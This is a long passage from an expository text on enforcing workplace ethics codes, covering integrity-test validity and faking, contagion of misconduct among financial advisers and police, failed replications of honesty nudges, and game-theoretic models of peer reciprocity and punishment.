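The closest real equivalent of this screen is the integrity test, a questionnaire that employers use to predict dishonest or disruptive behaviour at work. There are two types. In an overt test, applicants answer direct questions about their attitudes to theft and other dishonesty, and sometimes about their own past offences. In a personality-based test, the purpose is hidden and the questions are about traits such as reliability and conscientiousness.

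Researchers judge such a test by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and a later outcome, such as a supervisor's rating or a record of disciplinary offences. A coefficient of 0 means that the scores don't help predict the outcome, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. If the coefficient is 0.31 and both scores and outcomes follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50 by chance.

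The published coefficients are usually higher than the observed correlations because researchers correct for measurement error and range restriction. Measurement error arises because two supervisors often rate the same employee differently, which lowers the observed correlation. Researchers therefore divide that correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Range restriction occurs when an employer hires only people with high scores. Their scores differ little, so they predict the outcome less well than scores would among all applicants. In the most influential estimate for integrity tests and job performance, an observed correlation of 0.25 rose to 0.35 after the correction for measurement error, with a reliability of 0.52, and to 0.41 after the correction for range restriction.

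That estimate comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) collected 665 validity coefficients, and *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) published the findings. The 0.41 is based on 23 of these, covering 6,674 people who took the test as applicants and whose supervisors rated them later. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter rules for including studies and found much lower figures. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an estimate in between.

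| Source | Outcome | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues | Job performance, rated by supervisors | 0.41 |
| Ones and colleagues | Misconduct of all kinds, overt tests | 0.39 |
| Ones and colleagues | Misconduct of all kinds, personality-based tests | 0.29 |
| Ones and colleagues | Theft alone, overt tests | 0.13 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Job performance | 0.15 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct, as employees report it themselves | 0.42 |
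| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct, from employers' records | 0.15 |
| Sackett and colleagues | Job performance | 0.31 |

The figures from Ones and colleagues are for applicants tested before hiring, with outcomes that did not depend on employees' own admissions. They include both corrections, while those from Van Iddekinge and colleagues include only the first. The missing correction for range restriction explains little of the gap, since an illustrative version of it raised the 0.15 for job performance only to 0.18.

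For an ethics code, the rows on misconduct matter more than those on job performance, and their correlations depend heavily on how researchers learn of the misconduct. Self-reports give high correlations, partly because people who admit past theft on the test will also admit it on the next questionnaire. The correlations are low when researchers use employers' records, partly because these miss undetected offences. The true figure may lie in between. Ones and colleagues checked whether poor records could explain their low result for theft, and found that even if the records' reliability were only 0.30, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.13 to 0.20.

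The hypothetical screen for cashiers illustrates the practical effect of these correlations. Before coaching, its correlation with theft is about 0.28, close to the estimate for personality-based tests. A correlation of 0.15, the figure for employers' records, corresponds roughly to a screen that rejects 40 percent of potential thieves and 20 percent of honest applicants. Such a screen would reduce the share of thieves from 10 percent of all applicants to 7.7 percent of those who pass.

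### The dispute over publishers' data

Much of the research on integrity tests comes from the companies that sell them. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers of all 43 tests then known to be in use in the United States. Some publishers sent computer printouts that nobody had written up. Only 247 of the 665 validity coefficients they analysed came from published studies or reviews.

Ones and colleagues found practically no difference between published and unpublished results. But a test publisher's own study can appear in a journal, so this comparison does not show whether publishers get better results than other researchers. Van Iddekinge and colleagues compared studies by who wrote them and found a corrected correlation with job performance of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

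A gap of that size is grounds for suspecting that publishers withhold disappointing results, but it does not establish bias, because publishers may instead know better which jobs suit their tests. In a reply, *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected that the new meta-analysis used only part of the available data and counted scales that were not integrity tests. Other critics complained that it left out laboratory studies and comparisons of whole workplaces before and after testing began.

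Later researchers tried but failed to reconcile the two meta-analyses. The older one does not list its studies with their individual results, and publishers supplied much of its data privately, so nobody outside the original team can check them. The 0.31 in the table is a compromise based on no new data. It is the average of the two estimates, weighted by sample size, after adjustments that put the older at 0.44 and the newer at 0.18.

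Sackett and colleagues also stress that validity varies between workplaces. Integrity tests have an average validity of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.20, among the largest for any method they list. In about one workplace in ten, the correlation would be below 0.05, which is practically useless. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, have the highest average validity, at 0.42, but it varies almost as much. These figures are for job performance, so an employer cannot tell from them which method is best at keeping out people who would break its code.

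### Faking and coaching

Job applicants have a reason to describe themselves as honest. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability. They may really be somewhat more conscientious than other people, but the traits with the largest differences varied with the job and were different in sales, for example. This suggests that applicants emphasised whatever they thought the employer wanted.

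Faking makes a test less predictive when some applicants exaggerate more than others, particularly when the dishonest exaggerate most. If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, their ranking would not change and the test would predict just as well. Honesty tests are vulnerable to faking because the people they are meant to screen out are the most willing to lie on them.

Ones and colleagues answer that the tests still have value despite faking, because the applicants in their data had reason to fake and their scores still predicted later behaviour. This is a good answer for ordinary faking, since the coefficients already include its effect, but it does not cover coaching that spreads after the research is over. An employer who relies on a coefficient from the 1980s is assuming that today's applicants know no more about the test than applicants did then.

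*The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (1996) reports an experiment on whether people can be coached to pass integrity tests. The experimenters told some participants simply to take an overt and a covert test, and told others to make a good impression. They gave three further groups simple rules for answering the overt test, the covert test or both, along with advice on avoiding the built-in scales meant to detect faking. The experiment produced strong evidence that people can be coached to pass the overt test.

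Employers sometimes warn applicants against faking, but Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* that the warnings in past studies varied in type and effectiveness. Candidates can also fake answers in interviews about values, as they can on overt tests. A candidate for the culture interview at Anthropic, an AI company, can prepare by reading what the company has published about its values. An employer can make such preparation less useful by asking for evidence that is hard to invent, such as a past decision that a former colleague can confirm.

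### Dismissed advisers and their next employers

An employer that dismisses someone for misconduct improves its own staff, but the person may find work elsewhere. Researchers can measure how often this happens among American financial advisers, because regulators keep public records of advisers' jobs and of the complaints and sanctions against them.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Past misconduct therefore helped predict future misconduct, and an employer could look it up for free, without relying on the applicant's answers.

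About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. So about 72 of every 100 offenders stayed in the industry, around 50 by keeping their jobs and 22 by joining a competitor. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing advisers and to pay less.

These firms could see the records, so they did not hire offenders out of ignorance. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that customers differ in how well they can judge an adviser, and that some firms cater to people who do not check. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly residents and low levels of education. A firm with customers who do not check loses less business by employing an offender, and it can hire offenders more cheaply.

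This is Schneider's cycle at the level of an industry. Strict firms dismiss offenders and tolerant firms hire them, so the difference between the firms grows. Selection may not explain all of that difference, since advisers can also pick up misconduct from their colleagues. The records are also incomplete, because they contain only reported cases.

Rehiring also makes dismissal a weaker deterrent. In the earlier example, an employee could gain 10,000 by steering a contract to a friend, and dismissal would cost her 50,000 in lost earnings. If she can expect a comparable job within a few months, she might lose only 15,000. Even a 60 percent chance of dismissal would then mean an expected loss of 9,000, which is less than the gain. Other firms would have to refuse to hire dismissed employees, or a regulator would have to withdraw their licences, because no single firm can fix this by dismissing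 more people.

### What selection costs

In the cashier example, three of every four people the screen rejects would have kept the rule. The ratio is worse when dishonesty is rarer. If only 1 percent of applicants would steal, the same screen rejects 198 honest people to keep out 6 thieves.

Critics of integrity tests have made this point, and Ones and colleagues reply that it wrongly assumes the employer would otherwise hire everybody. An employer with 1,000 applicants for 760 jobs has to reject 240 in any case. If it drew lots, it would reject about 216 honest applicants and 24 thieves. The screen rejects 180 honest applicants and 60 thieves, so honest applicants as a group do better with the screen.

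The reply is correct for one employer with too many applicants, but it does not help an honest person whose answers happen to look suspicious, because she fails the same test at every company that uses it. If those companies chose by lottery, she would eventually be hired. Integrity tests at least do not burden one racial group much more than others, as other tests can. According to Sackett and colleagues, the average difference between Black and white test-takers is 0.10 standard deviations on integrity tests and 0.79 on tests of general mental ability.

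A second drawback is uniformity. If Schneider's model is right, an organisation that hires for fit and loses the people who do not fit will end up with staff who see things in much the same way. That can strengthen a good code, because nobody has to explain why falsifying accounts is wrong. But like-minded staff may also overlook the same problems. Where deviance has become normal in Vaughan's sense, someone trained elsewhere is the most likely to question it. An interviewer who looks for people who "think like us" may turn that person away.

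Selection also depends on the honesty of whoever controls it. A manager who breaks the rules and wants subordinates to conceal it can ask ordinary questions about loyalty and discretion, and prefer candidates who say they would always take a problem to their boss first. The interview notes would look the same as those of an honest manager who wanted a reliable team.

Departures can weaken an ethics code in the same way as poor selection. After the reprisals against Jackall's accountant and his friend, employees who shared their view had good reason to look for work elsewhere, and each one who left made it less likely that anyone would object to the next false entry.

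## Socialisation by colleagues

The people who stay at a firm like Brady's also train new employees. A new bookkeeper there would have found a rule against false entries in the manual and worked with colleagues who remembered how the company had treated two men who objected to such entries.

### How a newcomer learns the working rules

A cashier's manual might require two people to count every drawer at closing time, but a new cashier learns from her colleagues whether anyone minds if she skips the second count on a busy Saturday. If the supervisor praises the cashier who closes fastest and never asks how he counted, she learns that speed is rewarded. When she signs for a count she did not witness, a colleague may shrug or make her do it again in front of everyone. She copies whatever seems normal, at first mainly to avoid standing out. After a few months at a strict branch, she counts twice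 even when she is alone, and it irritates her when a new colleague does not.

In *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization* (1958), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways of adopting a rule from others. In compliance, a person follows the rule to get a reward or avoid a penalty, so she stops when nobody with power over her is watching. In identification, she follows it because she values her relationship with the people who hold it, and she keeps following it as long as that relationship matters to her. In internalisation, she accepts the rule because it fits her own values, so she follows it regardless of who is watching or who taught it to her.

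Kelman tested the distinction on Black first-year students at an American college in the spring of 1954, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. They heard a recorded speaker argue that some private colleges should remain all-Black. When the speaker controlled money that their college needed, students tended to agree with him on questionnaires he would see, but not on anonymous ones. When he was an appealing fellow student, they also agreed anonymously, but the effect had largely gone a week or two later, whereas it lasted when he was an expert.

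The cashier will therefore keep counting twice at a new branch only if she has internalised the practice. If she did it because she liked her old colleagues, she may stop when she moves.

In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Socialization* (1979), John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein argued that how an organisation inducts newcomers affects what they do with its rules. It can train them as a group or singly, in a classroom or on the job, in a fixed order or at random, and with or without a timetable. It can give them an experienced member to imitate or not. It can also build on their existing identity or try to strip it away, as a military academy does. Van Maanen and Schein expected newcomers to carry on existing practice most faithfully when veterans train their own successors and when induction strips away the old identity. That suits an employer whose veterans follow the code, but one whose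 veterans don't might do better to train newcomers away from them.

Recruits who train in separate classrooms still learn from colleagues, however. Frake and Harmon (2023), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct*, describe training at the Chicago police academy, where recruits have about six months of lessons and then six to twelve months of supervised work in the field. In 2017 the US Department of Justice reported that only one out of six recruits came close to stating the legal standard for using force. A 1977 ethnography of a police academy found that instructors taught some rules badly because they assumed that cadets would later break them anyway. Recruits who are unsure what counts as proper conduct look to their classmates, with whom they spend the working day and much of their free time.

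### How colleagues teach wrongdoing

*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, 2003) describes three processes that make corruption ordinary: institutionalisation, rationalisation and socialisation.

Suppose a sales office misses its quarterly target by one contract, and the manager dates a contract from the following week a few days early. It works, so he does it again. Head office bases the next target on the inflated figures, and the office can now reach that target only by backdating more contracts. Soon the clerk routinely leaves the date blank on every contract. The practice has undergone institutionalisation, meaning that it has become part of how the office works and nobody has to decide on it any more. Staff excuse it through rationalisation, telling themselves that the customer loses nothing, that every competitor does the same, and that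 they would otherwise lose their bonuses.

Ashforth and Anand describe three ways of drawing in a new salesperson who would have refused to falsify a contract on her first day. Colleagues can reward her until her attitude shifts to match her interests. They can ask her to take small steps, first leaving a date blank, then filling one in, then telling an auditor that it is correct. Or a compromise can lead her into it, such as backdating one contract to save a colleague's job. The small steps are effective because objecting to the third would mean admitting that she should have objected to the first.

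An employee who has learned from colleagues that everyone cheats may still believe it after moving to an honest office. Frake and Harmon point out that people rarely talk openly about misconduct and confide only in those they trust. She can therefore watch honest colleagues for years and assume that they are hiding their own cheating.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, her main example of the normalisation of deviance and one that involved no corruption. The shuttle broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for no such damage.

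Vaughan found that when a flight produced a sign of danger, the engineers and managers responsible for the joint repeatedly acknowledged it formally, analysed the evidence and formally accepted the risk before the shuttle flew again. They took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and the next, slightly worse case looked like a small departure from what they had already accepted. Newcomers learned from the files and their colleagues that some damage was normal.

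Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. If she is right, neither sanctions nor selection would have helped much, because penalties do not deter people who believe they are complying, and the managers would all have passed an honesty test.

The evening before the launch is the hardest part of the story to fit into Vaughan's account. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had plainly not come to see the danger as normal. They recommended waiting for warmer weather because the forecast was far below the temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. Vaughan argues that the engineers had been taught to argue from numbers and did not have enough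 of them, so their worry did not count as a reason. But the reversal can also be read as the result of a customer using its power over a supplier, much as in Brady's company, and one reconstructed case is not enough to determine how much training and power each contributed.

### Influence, or similar people in similar jobs

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), in a draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?*, use the brokerage Stratton Oakmont as an illustration, but explain why the case proves little. Stratton Oakmont had a reputation for fraud, and regulators expelled it from the industry. Many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds.

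Colleagues might behave alike because they influence one another. They might also have been alike before they joined, because strict and tolerant firms end up with different people. Or they might each be responding to the same circumstances, such as a bonus for selling risky products or a supervisor who never checks. All three explanations predict clusters of misconduct, but they call for different remedies. An employer would separate offenders from other staff if the cause were influence, change its hiring if it were selection, and change the bonus or the supervisor if it were shared circumstances.

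Even when colleagues do influence each other, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. One incident can also count against several people. *Identifying misconduct-committing officer crews in the Chicago police department* cites a study in which more than half of all civilian complaints against police named more than one officer. Partners named in the same complaint will have similar records, whether or not one influenced the other.

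A convincing study therefore needs people whose colleagues change for reasons unrelated to their own honesty. Measuring the new colleagues' conduct before the two groups meet also helps.

### Advisers who met through a merger

Mergers between financial advisory firms come close to meeting both conditions. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in the published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?*, explain their method with a hypothetical merger. A firm with offices in Atlanta and Boston buys another firm with offices in both cities, and the two firms' offices in each city are combined. Suppose the bought firm's Atlanta advisers have a record of misconduct and everyone else has a clean record. The buyer's Atlanta advisers then gain colleagues with a record of misconduct, while its Boston advisers gain colleagues with clean records. If the Atlanta advisers commit more misconduct afterwards than the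 Boston ones, the cause cannot be their firm's pay scheme or its reasons for merging, because both groups share them.

The 2015 draft covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. It compares each adviser's record in the three years after the merger with the new colleagues' records in the three years before it. In the published version, advisers were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. The absolute change is small because misconduct is rare. About 1.8 percent of advisers in the draft's sample had a substantiated complaint within three years of a merger, and a 37 percent increase would raise that to about 2.5 percent.

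Dimmock and colleagues tested several other explanations. They randomly assigned advisers to the branches of their merged firm 5,000 times, and none of the false assignments produced an effect as large as the real one. The result hardly changed when they left out supervisors, so bad bosses do not seem to be the cause. If an office's lax controls were responsible, advisers who moved into the buyer's offices should have changed more than those already there, but they did not. The effect appeared stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

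The study gives stronger evidence that colleagues influence misconduct than of how they do so. An adviser might learn from new colleagues that misleading a client is acceptable, which would be socialisation in the full sense. He might equally learn a technique, or learn that offenders are seldom caught, and then calculate like the rational cheater of the deterrence condition. Complaints look the same in either case. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) still lists co-worker influence among the main factors in adviser misconduct, alongside individual characteristics and firm effects.

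Dimmock and Gerken (2018) restate the result for managers in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*. On average, each case of misconduct leads to 0.59 further cases through colleagues. A firm deciding whether to keep an offender should count these further cases too. Dimmock and Gerken add that bad conduct seems easier to learn than good conduct.

### Police officers in London, Chicago and Dallas

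The behavioural economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart followed about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. They used people's moves between groups to study how colleagues influence misconduct. According to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion*, allegations against an officer became more likely after colleagues with a record of misconduct joined the group, and less likely when the number of such colleagues fell.

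The study's main estimate is that a 10 percent increase in colleagues' past misconduct raises an officer's own later misconduct by 8 percent. PBS illustrates the increase as one more accused officer in a group of ten. Read more strictly, a 10 percent increase would be a rise from, say, ten accused officers in a hundred to eleven, and each accused colleague would have far more influence. On either reading, transferring an offender to another team raises the risk of misconduct in that team.

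Frake and Harmon studied 11,121 Chicago police officers in 266 training cohorts. Everyone who answers a call for applicants receives a random number, which determines their cohort. Applicants cannot postpone, so they cannot pick their classmates. Frake and Harmon compared each cohort with others that started in the same year and had largely the same instructors.

Officers whose classmates had drawn more complaints during training later drew more complaints themselves. Each standard deviation increase in classmates' complaints was associated with about 5 percent more complaints, or roughly 25 extra complaints against the cohort. As the average officer received 0.55 complaints a year, this amounts to one additional complaint in about 36 years of service. The effect shrank over the first decade and then remained stable. Classmates spent a year together at the academy, and their small influence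 on one another persisted long after the department had assigned them across 25 districts.

The study counts complaints against classmates after the recruits have met, so an unruly recruit may have led his classmates to misbehave, and the complaints against them would then seem to explain those against him. The merger study avoids this problem, which probably matters little here because each cohort has about 50 people.

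Managers' influence seemed less lasting than that of the cohort. Complaints against an officer rose by about 8 percent for each standard deviation increase in the complaints his new supervising sergeant had received over the previous five years. Once the officer moved to another sergeant, the effect weakened and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It also appeared only before the sergeant had written the officer's annual review. In Kelman's terms this looks like compliance, because officers adapted to a sergeant while he could still reward them for it. The lasting effect of the cohort looks more like internalisation, though the data don't show what officers believed. The department did not assign sergeants by lottery, but Frake and Harmon found no sign that it matched complaint-prone officers with complaint-prone sergeants.

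The sergeants who had been recruits in cohorts with many complaints later had subordinates with more complaints. The increase was 5 to 9 percent per standard deviation of cohort complaints, although the lower estimate is statistically weak. A department that improves its academy today may therefore have to wait for the full benefit until the sergeants trained at the old one retire.

*Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (Simpson and Kirk, 2022) found no evidence that misconduct spread between officers in Dallas. The study used records of more than a million emergency calls in 2013 and 2014 to work out which of 3,475 officers had worked together on a given day. Officers who answered calls with previously disciplined colleagues were no more likely to be disciplined later. An officer's own disciplinary record and the poverty of the neighbourhoods they patrolled were better predictors.

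The Dallas result need not contradict the other two. Officers who meet at a crime scene have less time to influence each other than classmates do. The Dallas data also include only misconduct that the department punished, and officers do not have to learn the most common offences, such as breaking the sick-leave policy, from colleagues at a crime scene. However, Simpson and Kirk point out that the London study linked officers through shared line managers, so some of the apparent influence of colleagues there might come from the manager. The Dallas study is observational too, and its main estimate changed considerably with assumptions about how quickly influence fades.

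### Bankers reminded of their job

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tried to measure the norms of an entire occupation. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), they recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered questions about their work and the rest about their leisure. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which outcomes could earn them money.

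People who report their coin tosses honestly should win about half of them. Bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, which implies that they misreported about 3 percent of their losses. Those who had answered questions about banking reported winning 58.2 percent, which implies that they misreported about 16 percent. Employees in other industries did not become more dishonest when questions reminded them of their jobs. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal concluded that the prevailing business culture in banking undermines honesty.

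Vranka and Houdek (2015) criticised this conclusion in *Many faces of bankers' identity*. Questions about banking may also bring to mind money or the public's stereotype of the greedy banker, and either could affect bankers' conduct even if they had learned nothing from colleagues.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks willing to take part after so much bad publicity might be unusually confident in their staff. That is possible, but it would mean that the original result applies only to some banks. The experiment is in any case indirect evidence about socialisation, because the researchers did not observe how the bankers had acquired their norms.

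### Training, pledges and reminders

Organisations cannot easily choose what colleagues teach each other at the till or in the patrol car. They can use much cheaper official substitutes, such as requiring a course, collecting signatures or printing a reminder on a form.

The best evidence for training again comes from American financial advisers. In 2010, regulators changed a qualifying exam to cover more technical material and less on rules and ethics. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had taken different versions of the exam. Those who passed the version with more on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave an employer caught up in a scandal, so the training seems to have affected what they would tolerate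 as well as their knowledge of the rules.

They had also entered the profession earlier, so a difference between generations could explain part of the gap. An exam is more demanding than most corporate training, because candidates must study for it and cannot qualify if they fail. Boeing's half-day session was much less demanding.

Boeing also had them sign a pledge. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a test of such pledges on students at a leading French business school. They played a game in which one player sees two rolls of a computerised die and can profit by lying to another player about them. Students who had first taken a solemn oath to tell the truth lied less when the lie would hurt the other player. The oath made no difference when the lie would benefit both players. This result is awkward for employers, because many breaches of a code benefit both parties to a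 deal at the expense of outsiders.

The wording of an oath also matters. In 2024 Janis Zickfeld and colleagues published a test of 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could evade tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. Participants played within minutes of swearing the oath, whereas a Boeing employee might face temptation a year after signing.

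The case for moral reminders once looked much stronger. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The students then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, and were paid by the number of grids they solved. Among those who could inflate their own scores, students who had recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solved grids than those who had recalled books. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* notes that signing an honour code also reduced cheating in this research, whereas the amount of money at stake and the chance of detection made no significant difference. An employer could conclude from these results that a moral reminder costs less than monitoring and works better.

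In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published results from 25 laboratories that had repeated the commandments experiment under a plan fixed in advance. The main analysis used data from 19 of the laboratories, with 4,674 participants. Students who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more solved grids than the others, a difference close to zero and opposite to the predicted direction.

In 2012, a related study by Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The evidence included two laboratory experiments and the records of more than 13,000 car insurance policies. Customers who signed first declared about 10 percent more miles, which could raise their premiums. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported six new experiments in which the position of the signature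 made no difference. A year later, the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data could not be genuine, because the distances driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the article in September 2021.

These failures leave little reason to expect a passing moral reminder to make people more honest. Publication bias is a further reason to doubt nudges in general. *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, a statistics blog post, discusses a review that found an average effect of more than 0.4 standard deviations. The review's own correction for severe publication bias reduced that to 0.03, although the review found only partial support for assuming bias that severe.

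These failures do limited damage to other claims. The retracted study compared two places for a signature, so its retraction does not show whether employers should ask for one at all. The 25 laboratories tested the commandments but not the honour code. Neither failure affects the evidence from merged brokerages and police cohorts, which comes from years of official records. The commandments experiment did not test socialisation by colleagues, because students who listed the commandments for a stranger did not see how anyone else reacted to cheating and had no colleagues to face the next day.

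## Reciprocity between colleagues

Reciprocity, the last of Zelizer's four routes to enforcement, is based on colleagues' dependence on each other. Having to face her colleagues the next day can keep a cashier honest even if she sees nothing wrong with taking a twenty from the till. She needs the woman who shares her drawer to swap shifts, cover her breaks and back her up when a customer complains.

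Reciprocity only requires that an employee wants something from her colleagues in future. Unlike socialisation, it can therefore uphold a rule that nobody has accepted or made a habit. In Kelman's terms it is closest to compliance, except that the people with power over her are her equals.

### The repeated-game condition

Game theorists study this kind of dependence as a repeated game, in which the same people face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the two cashiers decide each month whether to keep the rule against taking money. While both keep it, each gets a payoff R, which includes the value of the other's help. A cashier who breaks it gets a larger payoff T that month. Her colleague then stops trusting her, and from the next month on she gets only P, which is less than R.

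The outcome depends on how much the cashier cares about later months. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. A payoff two months away then has the weight δ², and so on. Her two options are worth:

keeping the rule: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

breaking the rule: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the rule is worth at least as much as breaking it when

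δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the weight must be at least 4/8, or 0.5. At 0.5, honesty and theft are both worth 12. At 0.8, honesty is worth 30 and theft 18. At 0.4, honesty is worth 10 and theft about 11.3, so she steals.

The weight reflects both her patience and the chance that the two will still be working together. If she values a payoff next month at 95 percent of the same payoff today, and there is a 90 percent chance that they will still share the drawer, the weight is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The rule then holds easily. If the branch loses or reshuffles half of its pairs every month, the weight falls to about 0.48 and the rule fails, even though the cashiers are as patient as before and the till holds no more money.

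Slow discovery has a similar effect. If a theft comes to light only at the annual stocktaking, the thief enjoys the higher payoff for a year before she loses her colleague's trust. The relevant period is now a year, so a monthly weight of 0.86 becomes a yearly one of about 0.15.

The condition assumes that trust never returns. If the colleague forgives a theft after one month, the thief gains 4 now and loses 4 next month. She gives next month less weight, so she always gains by stealing. Even when the condition holds, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. Two cashiers who each expect the other to steal have no trust to lose, and both will steal.

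The same arithmetic applies to concealment. Suppose two cashiers sign off each other's false refunds. R is what each earns per month while both keep quiet, T is what one would get by turning the other in, and P is what the informer would earn afterwards, when nobody helps her. With the same numbers, the scheme is stable at any weight of 0.5 or more. Low turnover therefore protects dishonest pairs as well as honest ones, and an employer who rotates staff to break up collusion also breaks up relationships that kept people honest. Paying for information targets collusion more selectively than rotation does. If a reward raises T from 10 to 20, the cashiers need a weight of at least 0.78 to keep quiet, though a pair with a weight of 0.86 would still do so.

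### Punishment by peers

In this game a colleague can only withdraw her trust. Real colleagues can also punish actively, by telling someone off or refusing a favour. The punisher loses time and goodwill while everyone else shares the benefit, so a purely selfish person would leave the punishing to others.

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people punish anyway. They put 112 students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four members, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each member earned 32, but if one member kept all his tokens while the others contributed theirs, he earned 44 and they each earned 24.

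The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had given and could assign points to one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. It also cost the punisher tokens, from 1 token for a single point to 30 for ten. Some students stayed in the same group, while others met a new random group each round. The average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens, were:

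| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New members each round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Everyone knew that each part would end after ten rounds. Selfish players would therefore not pay to punish anyone in the last round or, reasoning backwards, in any earlier round. The students still punished each other, and they punished the lowest contributors most. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away roughly two thirds of their earnings for the round. When a member of these groups who had given less than everything was punished, they gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

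Students punished even in groups they would almost certainly never meet again, so the hope of future cooperation cannot be their only motive. In the working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999) point to anger. Free riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators, which were stronger the further someone fell below the group's standard. Stable membership still helped, since most members of the fixed groups ended up giving everything, while the changing groups never settled on a common standard and gave about a third less than the fixed groups in the final round.

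Groups initially earned less with punishment than without it. By the last round, they earned about 20 percent more with it in the fixed groups and 10 percent more in the changing ones. A team that starts to confront rule-breakers may likewise go through an unpleasant period before it sees any benefit.

Without punishment, cooperation can collapse even if few people are fully selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who are willing to cooperate if others do, but want to contribute a little less. If everyone gave 10 percent less than the group had given in the previous round, contributions would fall from 20 tokens to under 8 by the tenth round. A rule that cashiers count the drawer twice could erode in the same way, with each cashier slightly less careful than the colleagues she watches.

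The students in the experiments punished people who had cost them money, but ethics codes often protect customers, shareholders or the employer. Fehr and Gächter's examples from outside the laboratory show the difference. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities very effectively enforced the strikers' rule, rather than the employer's, by expelling strike-breakers from football teams and choirs and making them sing alone in chapel.

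### Punishment of people who cooperate

Even in Zurich, students sometimes punished those who had given more than average. Possible reasons in a questionnaire afterwards included mistakes, a wish to earn more than everyone else, and revenge by free riders who blamed the cooperators for earlier punishment.

Some people punish group members who contribute as much as they do or more, and this is much more common in some places than in others. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students could pay one token to take three from another member of their group. In Boston, they rarely punished anyone who had given as much as they had or more. In some other cities, they punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

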